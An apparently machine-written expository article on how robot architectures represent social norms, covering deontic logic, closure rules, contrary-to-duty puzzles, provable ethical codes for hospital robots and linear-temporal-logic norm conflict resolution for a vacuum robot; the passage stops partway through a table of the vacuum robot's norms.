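# How robot architectures represent social norms

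## What a robot must represent to have a norm

A robot architecture is the arrangement of programs with which a robot senses its surroundings, chooses actions and moves. In a fenced-off factory cell, those programs need little information beyond the task. A robot that works among people, in a hospital, home or shop, also has to respect social norms, which are people's expectations of each other's behaviour, such as waiting in the queue, knocking before entering and speaking quietly. Few of these norms appear in the robot's instructions, so its designers have to decide how the robot represents them and how it finds the ones that apply where it is.

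Suppose a delivery robot with a camera and a microphone brings a parcel to the front desk of a public library and announces its arrival through a loudspeaker. Such announcements are useful in the street, but people must be quiet in the library.

### The parts of a norm

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough members of a community both follow it and demand it of one another. The definition has four parts: an action, a context, a deontic operator ("do" or "do not") and a community's expectation.

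The action can be performing a physical or mental act, omitting one, or bringing about an outcome. "Being quiet" is an outcome, and a robot has no motor command for it. Someone has to specify that a delivery announcement at full volume counts as noise, that rattling over a door sill probably does too, and that the hum of the cooling fan does not. Logicians call such a statement a constitutive norm. The thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) writes it as C(A, B | Y), meaning that A counts as B in context Y. Regulative norms, which make something obligatory, forbidden or permitted, are closer to what people ordinarily mean by "norm".

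The context is the condition under which the norm applies. Place alone seldom determines the context. *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2015) lists time of day, roles, relationships and the current activity, as well as place, among the cues people use to recognise a context. A library during a children's reading hour is a different context from the same room an hour later. The norms people name for one everyday scene are rarely the ones they name for another.

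The deontic operator marks the action as obligatory (O), forbidden (F) or permitted (P). Without it, the robot would only have "library" paired with "noise", and could just as well infer that libraries are places for making noise.

Community expectation separates norms from habits. Many people put milk in their coffee, but nobody demands it of others, so Malle and colleagues count it as a widespread preference. They count lining up to order the coffee as a norm. On their account, an agent complies with a norm only if it knows that the community follows and demands the behaviour, and acts for that reason. A delivery robot that is quiet in the library only because it has soft wheels and no loudspeaker is therefore not complying with a norm. Some engineers require less of a robot. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) represents each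 norm as the stated wish of one particular person, whatever the community thinks of it.

Four parts are enough to write down "in the library, noise is forbidden", but a robot may need more to act sensibly on it. One addition is the norm's strength. English speakers distinguish what is "frowned upon" from what is "forbidden", and Malle and colleagues found high agreement on how such terms rank. They propose an operator that takes a value from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed), with a confidence interval that reflects how widely people observe the norm. The library norm also has a time limit, because it applies only while the robot is inside, and an exception, because a robot that detects smoke should not keep quiet. It also depends on people's roles, since the librarian at the desk may talk at normal volume while readers should whisper. In the classroom example of Malle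 and colleagues, a learning program that ignores roles wrongly infers from observations of pupils and teachers that the teacher keeps violating norms.

The core of a norm can be written as C → D(A), meaning that if context C holds, then operator D applies to action A. The arrow is awkward because in classical logic an "if–then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. For a robot out in the street, the statement "if I am in the library, I must shout" is therefore true. To avoid this, Malle and colleagues offer D(A, C) as an alternative, in which the operator relates the action to the context directly.

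### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Deontic logic, the branch of symbolic logic that studies these notions, usually takes obligation as basic and defines the others from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the traditional scheme, where ¬ means "not":

| Status of A | Definition | In the library |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | O(A) | Keeping the volume low |
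| Forbidden | F(A) = O(¬A) | Announcing the parcel aloud |
| Permitted | P(A) = ¬O(¬A) | Driving to the desk |
| Optional | ¬O(A) and ¬O(¬A) | Taking the ramp when the lift would also do |

A designer could also start from permission and define O(A) as ¬P(¬A). Either way, one operator is enough, and "be quiet" and "make no noise" are the same norm if quiet means the absence of noise.

In the traditional scheme, "permitted" includes whatever is obligatory, whereas the midpoint of the 0-to-1 scale represents only what is optional. A program that confuses "permitted" with "optional" will answer "no" when a visitor asks whether it is permitted to be quiet in the library, because being quiet there is obligatory.

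An obligation O(A) does not make A true. A robot whose horn has jammed on, for example, is making noise even though it is obliged to be quiet. It must represent both facts to detect the violation and respond by apologising and leaving.

The scheme also assumes that obligations never conflict, which will not always be true for robots. It sorts every action into exactly one of three classes, obligatory, optional or forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, given the definitions, this is equivalent to the claim that O(A) and O(¬A) never hold together. But both hold if the library requires silence and the delivery company requires the robot to announce every parcel aloud. Malle and colleagues expect such conflicts and want the robot to weigh the strengths of the norms involved, which goes beyond the traditional scheme.

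### Actions that no norm mentions

Suppose the librarian is away and the robot could leave the parcel on a reading table, but the library has no rule about parcels. A closure rule supplies the default. Under permissive closure, as Olson and colleagues define it, an action counts as permissible unless the program can prove it impermissible. Prohibitive closure treats an action as impermissible unless the program can prove it permissible. Both rely on "negation as failure", which means treating a statement as false when it cannot be proved.

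Neither default works for everything a robot does. The delivery robot would need explicit permission to turn its wheels under prohibitive closure alone, while permissive closure alone would let it do anything its norms don't mention. Olson and colleagues suggest choosing the default by the kind of act, with prohibitive closure for sharing personal information and permissive closure for walking or sitting. The library robot could likewise be allowed by default to drive around but forbidden by default to read out what someone has borrowed.

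The choice between permissive and prohibitive closure also determines the effect of a perception error. If the camera fails to recognise the library, the norm about noise never becomes active. Under permissive closure, the robot announces its parcel at full volume. Under prohibitive closure, it stays silent because it cannot establish that announcements are allowed there, and the parcel may go back to the depot.

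People who learn a set of rules face the same gap. Nichols and Gaus, in *Unspoken Rules*, note that nobody has expressly allowed or forbidden many of the actions open to learners, who could treat them either as permitted or as forbidden. Legal theorists have argued about this gap too. According to *Mind the (Legal) Gap. Completeness and Closure of Normative Systems*, Alchourrón and Bulygin showed in *Normative Systems* that the principle "what is not expressly forbidden is permitted" cannot support the claim that every legal order is necessarily complete. A robot's designer is in a simpler position than a judge and can add a closure rule to cover such actions, but the designer has to choose the rule because it does not follow from the list of norms.

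A permission that somebody has stated (a strong permission) differs from one that results from silence (a weak permission). *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) gives the example of a set of rules that allows both having and not having cats but does not mention bobcats. Having a cat is strongly permitted, while having a bobcat is at most weakly permitted. The difference matters to a robot when the rules change. If a library's rules allow laptops and do not mention robots, a new ban on robots only fills a gap, but a new ban on laptops contradicts a stored norm, and someone has to determine which prevails.

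### Where a norm enters the architecture

Most robot architectures divide the work among components, and the norm of being quiet in a library can affect nearly all of them. The perception component has to classify the room and estimate how loud the robot is. Without a usable microphone, the robot has no loudness estimate to apply the norm to. The belief store, a database of what the robot currently takes to be true, holds "this is a library" and possibly the norms too.

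Malle and colleagues give each of the three operators a different role in the goal manager, which decides which goals the robot pursues and in what order. An obligation creates a goal, with a priority that depends on the norm's strength. A permission confirms a goal the robot already has, and a prohibition stops the robot from pursuing a goal if that would involve a prohibited action or consequence. Olson and colleagues instead place norms in the planner, which puts together the actions needed to reach a goal. Norms there act as preconditions, so a plan runs only if the program can show that the plan is permissible. An obligation therefore creates no goal. A robot told that it must return overdue books would be allowed to return them, but wouldn't do so until something else gave it that goal.

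Motion control can apply the norm of keeping quiet as a speed limit on hard floors. The dialogue component can lower the volume, put the announcement on a screen, or explain to an impatient customer why the robot will not call out a name. In DIARC, a component-based architecture from Matthias Scheutz's group, norms also help determine whether the robot accepts a spoken command. A norm applied in only one component may do little good, since a robot that takes the quietest route to the desk could still play its announcement at street volume.

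### Stated norms and implicit ones

A robot can represent the library norm of keeping quiet as an explicit statement with a context, an operator and an action. The norm can also be implicit in a planner that adds a penalty for every decibel, or in a neural network that learns quiet behaviour from recordings of people in libraries, with no statement about noise in the software.

A librarian could read an explicit norm and object to it. The norm can also serve as an explanation when a visitor asks why the robot is whispering. If the library opens a café corner, someone only has to add one exception. A numerical cost is harder to interpret. An engineer can find the number and change it, but cannot tell from the number alone whether it represents a social norm, a wish to save battery or a guess that nobody revisited. A trained network doesn't even have such a number to find, and retraining it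 to permit talking in the café may change the robot's behaviour elsewhere.

Malle and colleagues make this point against programs that learn from rewards or from watching people. Such programs can report only that an action is the best one in the context. They cannot distinguish a norm from a desire, a habit or a convenient movement, and they cannot detect conflicts between norms because they have no norms to compare. Malle and colleagues propose a hybrid in which designers supply a starting set of explicit norms and the robot revises it through instruction, observation and people's disapproval. Implicit forms do have an advantage in matters of degree, such as how close a robot should pass to a reader's chair, where writing a separate sentence for every distance would be impractical.

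*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how well trained models follow unstated norms. It placed three planners built on multimodal language models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) in 550 simulated scenes. In each scene, a planner could reach an everyday goal with or without breaking a norm, such as by crossing a road on or off the crosswalk. When told nothing about norms, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. A broad hint such as "traffic rules" raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the specific rule raised it to 63.8%.

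The models evidently contained some of the relevant knowledge, since a hint that did not state the rule increased compliance by more than three quarters. But even with the rule in the prompt, they failed to follow it in over a third of trials. The planner missed the norm less often (12.5% of trials, down from 47.3%), but it more often sacrificed the norm to the goal or the goal to the norm (21.9%, up from 6.8%). A rule in a prompt is therefore only partly explicit, because people can read and edit it but a trained model determines its effect.

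Zhao and colleagues also tested other aids, but only on Gemini 3 Pro. Adding five general norms retrieved from a large collection raised compliance only from 21.6% to 24.5%. A plain description of the relevant objects and their positions, with no norms, raised it to 67.1%. This suggests that the difficulty is identifying which features of a scene matter, but nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms were relevant, which weakens the comparison.

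### What a notation can state, and what that costs

Expressiveness is the range of norms that a notation can state. A notation with only yes-or-no facts can state "if in the library, no noise". It needs some way to refer to time to state "stay quiet until you have left", and it needs variables that range over readers and bags to state "do not touch any reader's bag", unless someone keeps an up-to-date list of every reader and bag.

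Tractability is whether the robot can do the reasoning that a notation requires in the time and memory it has. Suppose the robot must consider whether it is in the library, whether the library is open, whether anyone is reading nearby and whether the fire alarm is ringing. These four yes-or-no facts give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible situations, and n facts give 2 to the power n. The number grows exponentially, doubling with each added fact, so ten facts give 1,024 situations, twenty give about a million and thirty give about a billion. A program that examined a million situations per second would need about 18 minutes for thirty facts, nearly 13 days for forty and more than 35 years for fifty. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more facts in the same time.

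The number of possible plans grows in the same way. With ten available actions, there are 100 million sequences of eight steps. Malle and colleagues warn that comparing every candidate plan with the robot's whole network of norms could quickly lead to "computational explosion". They would limit the contexts in which the robot works, let the obligations of the current context guide its planning, and have it ask a person when a goal matches none of them. The worst case is often avoidable because most norms involve only a few facts, and many combinations of facts, such as a closed library full of readers, hardly ever occur.

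Some notations have a worse problem than slowness, which is that they allow undecidable questions. A question is undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly in finite time. The standard example comes from first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every statement in this logic, whether it follows from given premises. If the statement follows, a systematic search will eventually find a proof, but if it doesn't, the search may never end. A robot at the library door searching for a proof that it may announce its parcel therefore cannot tell whether it is about to find one or none exists. Its designers can set a time limit, after which the robot applies the closure rule, or restrict the notation so that every question is decidable.

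Robot designers have made very different trade-offs between how much a representation can express and how easily a robot can compute with it. The ten cases were chosen to show this range. They run from theorem provers that work with rich logics to navigation cost maps, which can express very little but which a robot can recompute as it drives. Temporal logic, belief intervals, overridable rules and language components fall in between. The cases also differ in which part of the robot holds the norms, from its perception to its speech.

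## Deontic logic: two hospital robots and a provable code of conduct

Because "forbidden" and "permitted" are defined in terms of "obligatory", a program can translate one kind of norm into another. To work out what follows from a whole list of norms, the program also needs axioms and rules of inference. A theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs, can then check whether an action is permissible before the robot takes it. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute proposed this for hospital robots in 2006. Their logic grew out of a simpler one, standard deontic logic (SDL), and much of what later logics added was a response to SDL's failures.

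### Standard deontic logic

SDL goes back to a system that the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. It takes propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if–then", and adds the operator O with two axioms:

- Axiom K: O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)). If "if p then q" ought to be true, and p ought to be true, then q ought to be true.
- Axiom D: O(p) → ¬O(¬p). If p is obligatory, its opposite is not.

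The logic has two rules of inference. Modus ponens lets us infer q from p and p → q. Necessitation lets us infer O(p) from p, but only when p is a theorem, meaning it can be proved without any assumptions about the world. A robot that has dropped a vial therefore cannot infer that it ought to have dropped it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the meaning of O through possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Each world has a set of acceptable worlds, in which everything obligatory in the original world is true. O(p) is true if p holds in all the acceptable worlds, P(p) if p holds in at least one, and F(p) if p holds in none. The semantics also requires at least one acceptable world, which is why axiom D holds. If p and ¬p were both obligatory, both would have to be true in that world, which is impossible.

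The actual world need not be acceptable, so SDL can describe a robot that breaks a norm. But SDL classes every world as either acceptable or unacceptable. If a norm requires delivery by noon, a world where the robot arrives a minute late and one where it never arrives are equally unacceptable.

SDL also makes every logical consequence of an obligation obligatory. If a robot ought to deliver the medicine, then it also ought to deliver the medicine or throw it away. Philosophers call this Ross's paradox, and the original example was about posting or burning a letter. A planner that treated each derived obligation as a separate goal could satisfy this one by throwing the medicine away.

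### Chisholm's puzzle on a hospital corridor

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described an ordinary situation that SDL cannot represent. In a robot version, a robot ought to deliver a patient's medicine, and it ought to be that if the robot delivers, it announces itself. If it does not deliver, it ought not to announce itself, since the patient would then wait for medicine that is not coming. In fact, the robot does not deliver. The norm against announcing is a contrary-to-duty norm, which applies only once another norm has been broken.

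Let d mean that the robot delivers the medicine and a that it announces itself.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(d) | Norm |
| 2 | O(d → a) | Norm |
| 3 | ¬d → O(¬a) | Contrary-to-duty norm |
| 4 | ¬d | Fact |
| 5 | O(d → a) → (O(d) → O(a)) | Axiom K |
| 6 | O(d) → O(a) | Lines 2 and 5 |
| 7 | O(a) | Lines 1 and 6 |
| 8 | O(¬a) | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 9 | O(a) → ¬O(¬a) | Axiom D |
| 10 | ¬O(¬a) | Lines 7 and 9 |

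Lines 8 and 10 contradict each other, although nothing about the situation is impossible.

O stands in front of the whole conditional in line 2 but only in front of the second half in line 3. Making the two alike doesn't help, because one of the norms then adds nothing to the rest, whereas a nurse who gave the robot these instructions would have told it something new each time. If line 3 becomes O(¬d → ¬a), it follows from O(d), because the robot delivers in every acceptable world and any statement that begins "if it does not deliver" is automatically true there. If line 2 becomes d → O(a), it follows from the fact that the robot does not deliver.

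### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. A prover given the first four lines of the table could therefore prove that the robot ought to unplug a ventilator. Logicians call this normative or deontic explosion.

Axiom D forbids conflicts, so an engineer might try deleting it. But explosion needs only axiom K and necessitation. Suppose that O(a) and O(¬a) both hold, and let q be any statement at all:

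1. ¬a → (a → q) is a theorem of propositional logic, so necessitation gives O(¬a → (a → q)).
2. Axiom K and O(¬a) then give O(a → q).
3. Axiom K and O(a) give O(q).

Axiom K causes the problem because it lets the prover combine obligations from different sources. Some logicians therefore give up aggregation, the step from O(p) and O(q) to O(p and q). Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte, in *Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation*, object that this blocks too many inferences. They use John Horty's example, in which Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and ought not to fight. Plainly he ought to perform alternative service, but this does not follow without aggregation.

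Combining two obligations whenever they are logically compatible is not safe either. O(¬a) implies O(¬a or q), which is compatible with O(a), and combining those two gives O(q) again. Meheus and colleagues instead combine obligations by default and withdraw any conclusion that turns out to depend on a conflict. This resembles defeasible deontic logic, in which exceptions and stronger norms can override a rule.

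### Obligations that depend on a condition

For Chisholm's puzzle itself, the best-known repair replaces O(q) with a two-place operator, O(q given p). It is true when q holds in all the best worlds in which p is true. This requires a ranking of worlds, where SDL only sorted them into two classes. For the medicine robot, the ranking could be:

1. It delivers and announces itself.
2. It delivers silently.
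3. It stays away silently.
4. It stays away but announces itself.

Delivery is then obligatory, because the robot delivers in the best world of all. Announcing is obligatory given delivery, and silence is obligatory given no delivery. All three norms are true together, and they remain consistent when the robot fails to deliver.

The robot still has to derive what it ought to do now from these conditional obligations. Inferring O(q) from O(q given p) and the fact p is called factual detachment, while inferring it from O(q given p) and O(p) is called deontic detachment. *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) shows that using both without restriction brings the contradiction back. Unrestricted factual detachment also has troubling results. Suppose that if a man kills his mother, he ought to do it gently. The fact that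 he is going to kill her would then imply that he ought to kill her gently, even though he could still leave her alone.

A common compromise permits factual detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any longer. If the robot is idling at its charger, it can still deliver, so it ought to deliver and announce itself. Once the ward has locked its doors for the night, the robot makes no delivery in any world still open to it, and in the best of those worlds it keeps quiet. This compromise works, but it requires the architecture to track what the robot can still change as well as what is true.

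### Whose obligation is it?

When two robots work on a ward, "it ought to be that the patient gets her medicine" doesn't specify which of them has to bring it. Logics of agency, called STIT logics after "seeing to it that", add an operator for "agent r sees to it that p".

A STIT model is a tree of moments that branches towards the future. Each complete path through the tree is a history. At any moment, the agent's available actions divide the histories that pass through that moment into groups, one for each action. Choosing an action rules out the histories in the other groups, but chance and other agents still determine which of the remaining histories comes about. The agent sees to it that p if p is true in every history that its action leaves open. A robot that hands over a pill sees to it that the patient has the pill, but not that the patient recovers.

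Horty showed that "r ought to see to it that p" cannot be defined by putting O in front of this operator, as "it ought to be that r sees to it that p". In his example, which Pigozzi and van der Torre retell, an agent with five dollars can keep them or gamble, and gambling leaves the agent with either ten dollars or nothing. The best history is the one in which the agent gambles and ends up with ten dollars. Under this definition, the agent therefore ought to gamble, although nobody could recommend that without knowing the odds.

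Horty therefore ranks actions instead of histories. One action is better than another if each of its histories is at least as good as every history of the other, and the reverse is not true. Neither gambling (ten or nothing) nor keeping the money (five for certain) is better than the other, so neither is obligatory. This rule suits an agent whose actions have uncertain results, as a robot's usually do, but it often ranks no action above the others, as may happen when every option could go slightly wrong.

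### Two robots in intensive care

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) propose that robots perform only actions they can prove permissible in a deontic logic that humans have chosen. This applies prohibitive closure to every action of any significance. The designers supply the ethical code, general truths (such as that "later than" is transitive) and local facts such as the hospital's floor plan. If the prover cannot determine whether an action is permissible, the robot pauses and asks its human overseers.

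They prefer proof to testing mainly because a robot can pass every trial so far and still fail the next one, whereas a proof covers every case its premises describe. They also want proofs in natural deduction, a style close to the way mathematicians argue, so that the overseers can follow them.

Bringsjord and colleagues set their example in an imagined hospital in 2020. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but recovering. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in severe pain and needs a very costly drug. R1 could end H1's life support to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists. R2 could delay H2's drug to save the hospital money. Bringsjord and colleagues compare four codes, labelled J, J*, O and O*. The table gives the codes descriptive names because O already stands for obligation.

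| Code | What the robots ought to see to | Best outcome provable? |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (J) | R1: life support ends | No |
| Extended harsh (J*) | R1: life support ends; R2: the drug is delayed | No |
| Humane (O) | R2: the drug is not delayed | No |
| Extended humane (O*) | R2: the drug is not delayed; R1: life support continues | Yes |

The codes are written in Horty's agency logic, as axiomatised by Yuko Murakami, with one operator for "sees to it that" and another for "ought to see to it that". The four possible outcomes are ranked from best to worst: both patients get their care, only the drug is delayed, only life support is lost, and both harms occur. The ranking uses plus and minus signs instead of numbers, so it doesn't commit anyone to adding up utilities.

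The prover then takes each code as a premise and tries to derive the best outcome. The proof for the extended humane code is short. This code includes the humane code, under which R2 ought to see to it that the drug is not delayed, and adds that R1 ought to see to it that life support continues. Both robots do what they ought to do, and a further premise links this pair of actions to the best outcome.

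The prover fails with the other codes for different reasons. Under the two harsh codes, R1 ends the life support, which rules out the best outcome. The humane code does not mention R1, so the best outcome is possible but not guaranteed.

Bringsjord and colleagues assume that robots do what they ought to do, but their formula for this assumption covers only what they call stringent obligations, in which a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that p. Each obligation in the codes has only one "ought", and the paper leaves it to a person working with an interactive proof system to establish that the obligations are stringent.

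Arkoudas and Bringsjord had already implemented this reasoning in software, but the paper reports no trial with a physical robot. On a real ward, the proof would leave many questions unanswered because it assumes its premises are true. If R2's camera misreads a label and the robot hands over the wrong drug, H2 will still be in pain even though the proof is valid.

The proof also doesn't show that the code is right. From the harsh code, the same prover would derive that R1 has a duty to end H1's life support, and only the ranking people supplied marks this as bad. Bringsjord and colleagues accept this limitation because they want to provide technology for whatever ethical theory the overseers choose.

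People also have to translate the code into formulas correctly. In the paper's extended harsh code, the English version gives R1 the duty to delay H2's drug, while the formula gives it to R2. The slip is harmless here, but a prover could not have caught it because it processes only the formula.

Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that their method also assumes the robots meet their obligations, and does not yet cover what a robot should do after a human colleague has failed to meet one. They illustrate the difficulty with a version of Chisholm's puzzle in which a surgeon does not perform a lifesaving operation, and report that they are working on mechanising a logic that can handle it.

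### Quantifiers and beliefs about beliefs

The intensive-care example involves two robots, two patients and two actions, so Bringsjord and colleagues could write out every norm by hand. A real hospital admits new patients every day, so its norms need quantifiers ("every" and "some"). Bringsjord and colleagues use quantifiers to formalize the first half of Isaac Asimov's First Law, that a robot may not harm a human being. In their formula, for every robot x, every human y and every state of affairs p, if p injures y, then x ought to see to it that p does not happen. They note that this formula needs a more expressive logic than the hospital example does.

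Bringsjord's group later developed the deontic cognitive event calculus. An event calculus uses first-order logic to represent when events happen and which facts they make true or false. The deontic cognitive version adds operators for what an agent perceives, knows, believes, intends and ought to do at a given time. Its obligations are conditional, much like O(q given p).

Belief operators can be nested, which matters on a ward because many duties depend on what other people think. Suppose R2 has not yet given H2 the drug but believes that the nurse believes it has. A norm can then require R2 to correct her. SDL cannot express this norm, and a simple list of facts would handle it badly because the nurse's belief differs from the facts. Separating beliefs from facts also lets designers write norms about uncertain perception, such as a duty to check a label before acting on it, although the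 robot still needs a camera that can read the label.

### The cost of a proof, and whether a robot can afford it

SDL is decidable. Checking whether a conclusion follows from the premises is PSPACE-complete, so the memory required grows polynomially with the length of the formulas, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

Murakami showed that the agency logic in the hospital example is decidable too. Agency logics require far more computation when they also represent time. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) cites a proof that checking whether a formula can be true is 2-EXPTIME-complete for one temporal STIT logic. In the worst case, running time grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the formula. That is about 65,000 steps for n = 4, about 4 billion for n = 5 and about 18 billion billion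 for n = 6.

Full first-order logic is undecidable, so the deontic cognitive event calculus, which contains it, is undecidable too. This partly affects the hospital example, because Bringsjord and colleagues suggest checking it by encoding its formulas in first-order logic, which lets them use fast general-purpose provers. A prover can show that a conclusion follows by producing a proof, but showing that it doesn't follow requires a second program to find a counterexample, a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. A general search for a counterexample may never end.

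Bringsjord and colleagues concede that proofs in the logics they recommend will take time, which could be a problem for a robot beside a patient. They argue, however, that ethical codes are small. They estimate that the code, general truths and local facts would total no more than four million formulas, and they cite work in which programs reasoned fast enough over sets of that size. They add that provers get faster every year and that other researchers already use logic to control perception and action in real time, a task they expect to be harder.

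The figure makes the reply seem stronger than it is, because the number of formulas is a poor guide to difficulty. A prover can quickly find a short proof among millions of irrelevant facts, but can fail to find one among twenty formulas that interact. The reply's more convincing point is that codes for particular jobs can be kept simple, as the hospital example was.

Brittleness seems the more serious worry. When the prover has no answer, the robot stops and asks humans, which is sensible for organ removal. But if R2 stops while a committee considers H2's painkiller, it delays the painkiller, which the humane code forbids. A contradiction is worse, because if two of the four million formulas conflict, a classical prover can derive that any action is permissible. The robot then has its proof, so the rule about consulting humans never applies. Such a robot needs a separate consistency check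 or a logic that limits what follows from a contradiction.

### Duties that change over time

The hospital formulas do not mention time, but many duties last for a while or begin when someone accepts a task. Rong and Ding's logic divides time into steps and adds the operators "next" and "until" to those for agency and obligation. Each agent has its own obligation operator. At every step, some of the agent's available actions are allowed, and the agent ought to see to it that p if p is true whichever allowed action it takes. A designer could state that R1 ought to monitor H1 until a nurse arrives, or that R2 ought to see to it that the drug is at the bedside three steps from now.

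Rong and Ding take their own examples from law. Someone who has received an offer to buy a phone can accept it, which creates a duty to pay and a duty to hand over the phone. Both duties begin at the next step. A robot that accepts a delivery request changes its own duties in the same way. Rong and Ding prove that their axioms yield all and only the valid formulas of the logic, and that the logic is decidable.

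The logic makes two assumptions that a hospital may not satisfy. First, every combination of the agents' available actions must be possible. If a lift has room for only one robot, "enter the lift" cannot be an available action for two, and the designer would have to write "try to enter the lift" instead. Second, each agent must have at least one allowed action at every step, which reintroduces axiom D. A robot with two conflicting duties has no allowed action, so the logic cannot describe its situation.

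## Linear temporal logic: a vacuum-cleaning robot with conflicting norms

A robot vacuum cleaner has conflicting duties every day because it cannot keep the floor clean while it recharges. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) lets the robot break norms, but assigns penalties for doing so and has the robot find the behavior with the lowest penalty. The paper writes the norms in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has no operator for obligation. Amir Pnueli introduced LTL in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, and robot engineers now use it to specify tasks.

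### Norms as statements about sequences

LTL divides time into steps. At each step, a basic statement such as "the robot is knocking" is either true or false, and a formula is true or false of a whole infinite sequence of steps. Four operators refer to later steps:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X p (next) | p is true at the next step |
| G p (always) | p is true now and at every later step |
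| F p (eventually) | p is true now or at some later step |
| p U q (until) | q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that |

Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, treat only X and U as basic operators. F p is short for "true U p", and G p is short for ¬F¬p. The operators describe the order of events but do not measure clock time.

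Four everyday norms look like this:

| Norm | Formula |
|---|---|
| Never block the fire exit | G ¬blocking |
| If someone asks for help, respond | G(asked → F responded) |
| If you bump into someone, apologise at once | G(bumped → X apologise) |
| Knock before you enter | ¬enter U knock |

The apology norm is a contrary-to-duty norm, since it applies only when the robot has bumped into someone, which it should not have done. Such norms led to a contradiction in standard deontic logic, but here the formula is an ordinary conditional and is consistent with G ¬bumped.

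Only the fire-exit norm bans individual states, so a designer could replace it with a list of bad states. Such a list wouldn't work for the knocking norm, because once a robot is inside an office, its position, the door and the people around it can be the same whether or not it knocked.

The knocking formula is slightly too strong, because p U q requires q to come true at some point. A robot that stayed at the charger and never knocked would break the norm. The formula (¬enter U knock) ∨ G ¬enter fixes this by adding "or never enters". It still covers only the first visit, and a norm for every visit needs a longer formula.

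### An automaton for knocking

A planner cannot check infinite sequences one at a time, so it translates each formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that processes a sequence step by step. We can build one by hand for the corrected knocking norm by working out what the norm still requires after each step. Until the robot knocks or enters, the whole norm still applies (the state "waiting"). If it knocks first, the norm requires nothing more ("cleared"). If it enters first, nothing it does later can satisfy the norm ("broken").

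| Current state | Robot does neither | Robot knocks | Robot enters without knocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Waiting | Cleared | Broken |
| Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The automaton accepts every sequence that never leads to "broken". Its state supplies the piece of history that a snapshot of the office lacked.

For other norms, such as "keep returning to the charger" (G F charging), no finite stretch of behaviour proves that the robot has kept or broken them. To cover such norms, Kasenberg and Scheutz use deterministic Rabin automata, which accept or reject a sequence according to which states they visit infinitely often and which they visit only finitely often.

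### The cheapest way to break a norm

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes the robot's world as a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. Kasenberg and Scheutz combine the MDP with the automata by pairing each world state with one state from every automaton. "In the office, cleared" and "in the office, broken" are then different states, so a planner can account for the robot's history using only the current state.

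Earlier planners used this construction to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that was most likely to satisfy the formula. If norms conflict, every policy has zero probability of satisfying them all, so every policy is equally good. Kasenberg and Scheutz also let the robot choose, at each step, whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it suspends a norm, that norm's automaton stays in its current state, as though the step had not happened, and the robot receives a penalty equal to the norm's weight.

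The exact definition is in Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*. Let τ be everything that happens to the robot, step by step, and let φ be a norm. The violation cost is

Viol_φ(τ) = the minimum of Σ_{t∈J} γᵗ over all sets of steps J for which τ∖J satisfies φ.

Here τ∖J is τ without the steps in J, and γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) is a discount factor that makes later steps count for less. The cost is the smallest discounted number of steps that must be deleted for the remaining steps to comply with the norm. With γ = 0.99, a robot that enters without knocking at step 3 and never does so again has a violation cost of 0.99³, or about 0.97.

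A norm system is a set of formulas φ₁, …, φₙ with non-negative weights w₁, …, wₙ, and its violation cost is the weighted sum Σ wᵢ Viol_φᵢ(τ). The robot follows the policy with the lowest expected cost, which is the average cost over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

To find this policy, the planner first looks for groups of combined states in which the robot can remain forever while every automaton accepts. It then uses value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates the cost of each state from the costs of the states that can follow it, until the costs settle. The planner does all this before the robot moves. As the robot runs, it reconsiders which past steps to treat as suspended, given what has happened since.

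This method does not cover every conflict, because some norms require a good step to be added and suspending a norm can only remove bad ones. If the norm is F delivered and the recipient has moved away, no deletion will make the formula true. Under the definitions in the two papers, every combined state then has the same maximum cost, so the robot again has no reason to prefer one policy to another, even with respect to its other norms.

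### Two rooms, a puddle and broken glass

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum cleaner with up to four norms:

| Norm | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | G roomsClean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | G(¬talk U ¬talking), for every human | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | G ¬robotDamaged | 200 |
| Do not injure humans or let them be injured | G ¬injured, for every human | 40,000 |

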